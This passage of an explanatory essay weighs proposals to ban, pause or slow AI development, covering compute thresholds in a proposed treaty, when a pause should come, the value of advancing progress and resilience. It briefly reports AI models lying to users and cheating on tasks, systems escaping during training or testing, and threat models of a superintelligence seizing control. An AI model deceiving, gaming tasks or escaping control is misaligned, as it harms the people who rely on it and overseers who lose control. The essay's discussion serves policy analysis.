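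Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, explain why they don't expect safety research to catch up. An AI system contains up to trillions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read its goals from them or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers also hadn't solved much easier problems when their report appeared in late 2025. Users could still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still lied to users and cheated on tasks.

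Some companies hope that AI will do most of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also need either early systems they could trust or a way to get useful work out of systems they couldn't. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work with much more caution than companies have shown, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble.

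Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would:

- ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed;
- require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² calculations;
- forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings;
- restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable.

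The last rule, which restricts research, is the most controversial. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but include the rule because better methods have been cutting the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, 10²² calculations would achieve what 10²⁴ achieve now. Without the rule, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

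The agreement would also have to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most people would hardly notice a ban, because they could keep using existing chatbots. But people would lose any benefits that better AI might have brought, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would also give up its lead.

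A review in Lawfare objects that the argument for near-certain doom depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. These uncertainties are a good reason not to share Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, but they aren't enough to dismiss a ban. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that the two are right, in which case p is 95%, and that otherwise p is 5%. The average is 23%. In the example with a threshold of 4.8%, a one-point cut in p would then be worth about five points of P. If p were 5%, the same cut would be worth about 400 points.

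Scher and colleagues think a ban is justified even if the risk is only 10%. In the same example, with a 10% risk, a perfect ban, which takes P from 0.95 to zero, gains 5.2, slightly more than the 5.0 gained by safety research that halves the risk. A ban that only halves P gains 2.6. The case for putting a ban first at this level of risk depends mainly on whether it is more achievable than the research, and today a global ban looks much less achievable. Scher and colleagues say that the political will doesn't yet exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as greater openness between governments.

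If p is close to 100% and research can't lower it, the case for a ban is overwhelming even if a ban is unlikely, because nothing else would help.

### When should developers stop?

A temporary halt works differently from a permanent one because it is meant to give safety research time to catch up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety progress takes time. If developers build the next generation of systems before they know how to make it safe, even excellent research may come too late.

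Suppose p is 10%, research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, and each year of waiting loses 2% of the benefits. With the same B and L as before, a year's delay is worth as much as permanently cutting P by about 7.5 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile as long as research removes at least about 0.9% of the remaining risk in that year.

Delay also makes safety funding more useful, up to a point. Suppose the risk starts at 40%, and extra money would double the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year, from 5% to 10%. If the technology arrives in five years, the money lowers the final risk by 7 percentage points, from 31% to 24%. If it arrives in ten, the money lowers the final risk by 10 points, from 24% to 14%. But permanently preventing the technology would make the safety research pointless.

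Safety research can strengthen the case for restraint. Reed describes a research group called Resolution that looks for mathematical results about alignment methods. If the group proved that a popular method faces a fundamental obstacle, developers who use it would have a specific reason to slow down, which would be harder to dismiss than a general warning.

People who want a delay disagree about when it should come. Bostrom prefers a pause after developers have built a powerful system but before they fully deploy it. Grace lists a related objection to slowing AI early: if most useful safety work can't be done until just before a dangerous system exists, it may be best to get close to building one and then stop.

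A late pause may also be easier to achieve. Delaying the arrival of powerful AI would mean slowing thousands of researchers and chip makers in many countries for years. Once a system has been built but not deployed, a government might need to persuade only the one or two companies that have it, and the danger would be easier to demonstrate. Anthropic's two-month delay in releasing a model unusually good at hacking was a small example of a late pause.

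Scher and colleagues want developers to stop much earlier. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so a developer trying to stop just in time might stop too late. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. Such a system might also help design more efficient methods, making limits on chips less useful. By then, chips would have spread more widely, and states might have built secret data centres.

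Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different dangers. A pause before deployment works best if developers can contain the finished system and study it safely. If a system could escape during training or testing, as less powerful ones did in 2026, the danger might begin before the pause. A late pause also depends on rivals being willing to wait when they are closest to succeeding. Preparing for one would cost little compared with slowing the whole field for years. Governments could set up inspections and agree on the rules in advance, even if they disagreed about how fast AI should develop.

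### Does direction matter more than speed?

Most technological progress has made life better, so slowing it down can seem reckless. Ord tests this concern by drawing humanity's future as a curve, with time along the bottom and the value of life at each moment as the height. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. If all progress came a year earlier, the curve would shift one year to the left.

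The result depends on whether the end of the curve moves too. Suppose humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid. Advancing progress by a year then replaces one year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality, so:

gain = final yearly value − present yearly value

But if some invention eventually destroys humanity, advancing all progress also brings that invention forward by a year. People reach every stage sooner but lose a year at the present quality of life:

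gain = −present yearly value

A delay has the opposite effects. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Nobody knows which kind of end humanity will have. If q is the chance that progress brings the end forward, the average gain from advancing everything by a year is:

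(1 − q) × final yearly value − present yearly value

If the final years are ten times as good as today, advancing progress is worthwhile if q is below 90%. If they are only twice as good, q must be below 50%. So faster progress can still be worthwhile even if humanity will probably destroy itself.

If the future is long, Ord's framework supports the conclusion of "Astronomical Waste" that reducing existential risk usually matters far more than speeding up progress. In a million-year future, advancing progress by one year is worth roughly as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks raising the chance of survival by that much is far easier, because advancing all progress by a year might take as much work as everyone on Earth does in a year.

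Beckstead reached a similar conclusion in 2013. If humanity has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion, its expected future is at least 10 billion years. Cutting existential risk by one in a million would add 10,000 years to that figure, while people could speed up development by a few decades at best. If existential risk instead stayed at 20% per century, the same cut would add only about four hours.

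The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a different reason to care less about speed. Progress can't continue at its present rate for more than a tiny fraction of the time humanity might last, because it will run into physical limits. If the world of 1900 had appeared in 1800, people in the nineteenth century would have lived much better, but later events would have been the same, only a hundred years early. Christiano argued that the distant future depends more on whether people learn to solve problems faster than they create them. He accepted that general progress matters enormously for the next few generations, so someone who cares mainly about living people has much less reason to agree with him.

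Differential technological development is Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 2040 and a defence against it in 2042, and each year in between carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Bringing both forward by a year leaves the total risk at almost 10%. Safety work that brings only the defence forward by a year cuts the risk to 5%, and so does restraint that delays only the weapon by a year.

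The strategy is harder to apply when one discovery increases both safety and risk. A tool that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Ord also points out that it might be right to delay some kinds of progress, which is uncomfortable for people who celebrate all of it. If advancing everything together would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, advancing the remaining parts must be even worse.

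Beckstead warns against focusing only on extinction, since people could also improve the long-term future by changing the values and institutions that guide it. A restraint policy that kept humanity alive under a permanent dictatorship would be bad in almost every respect except survival. Scher and colleagues take this objection seriously because their agreement would need surveillance of chips and researchers, but they think there is a greater danger that a race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

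### Preparing for AI that nobody has stopped

Resilience means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, for example by repairing software, detecting new diseases early and planning how companies and governments would respond to an accident. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argues for making it central, with alignment as only one part of a wider set of protections.

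Their strongest argument is that highly capable AI models will probably remain widely available. If so, making the leading companies' systems safe won't protect people from attacks that use other systems. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with 6 percentage points from the companies losing control of their own AI and 4 from other people misusing AI. Perfect alignment at those companies would still leave a 4% risk. Defences that halved the risk from misuse would then reduce it to 2%.

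Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who rely mainly on slowing advances in AI's capabilities to keep society safe. They think how quickly AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the technology itself, though they accept that slowing change can buy valuable time. If they are right, governments may have years to prepare even while AI improves quickly. Governments may have much less time if AI can soon speed up its own development and act without institutions having to adapt first.

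Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources to carry out than to prevent. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers might get powerful AI before anyone had fixed the weak points. Superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought of. These are good reasons not to rely on resilience against a superintelligence trying to take control, but resilience could still help against human attackers or weaker AI.

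Resilience is attractive partly because much of it, such as disease monitoring, would be useful even if AI turned out to be safe. It also requires less control over developers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* presents resilience as an alternative to measures such as restricting which models companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

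In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha also attributes companies' underinvestment to a form of free-riding. Their policies concentrate on preventing accidents and barely cover how the companies would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha suggests following nuclear safety and pandemic planning by setting up shared procedures, advance commitments and permanent bodies where companies and governments can coordinate. Governments could start on these without deciding how dangerous superintelligence is or whether anyone should build it.
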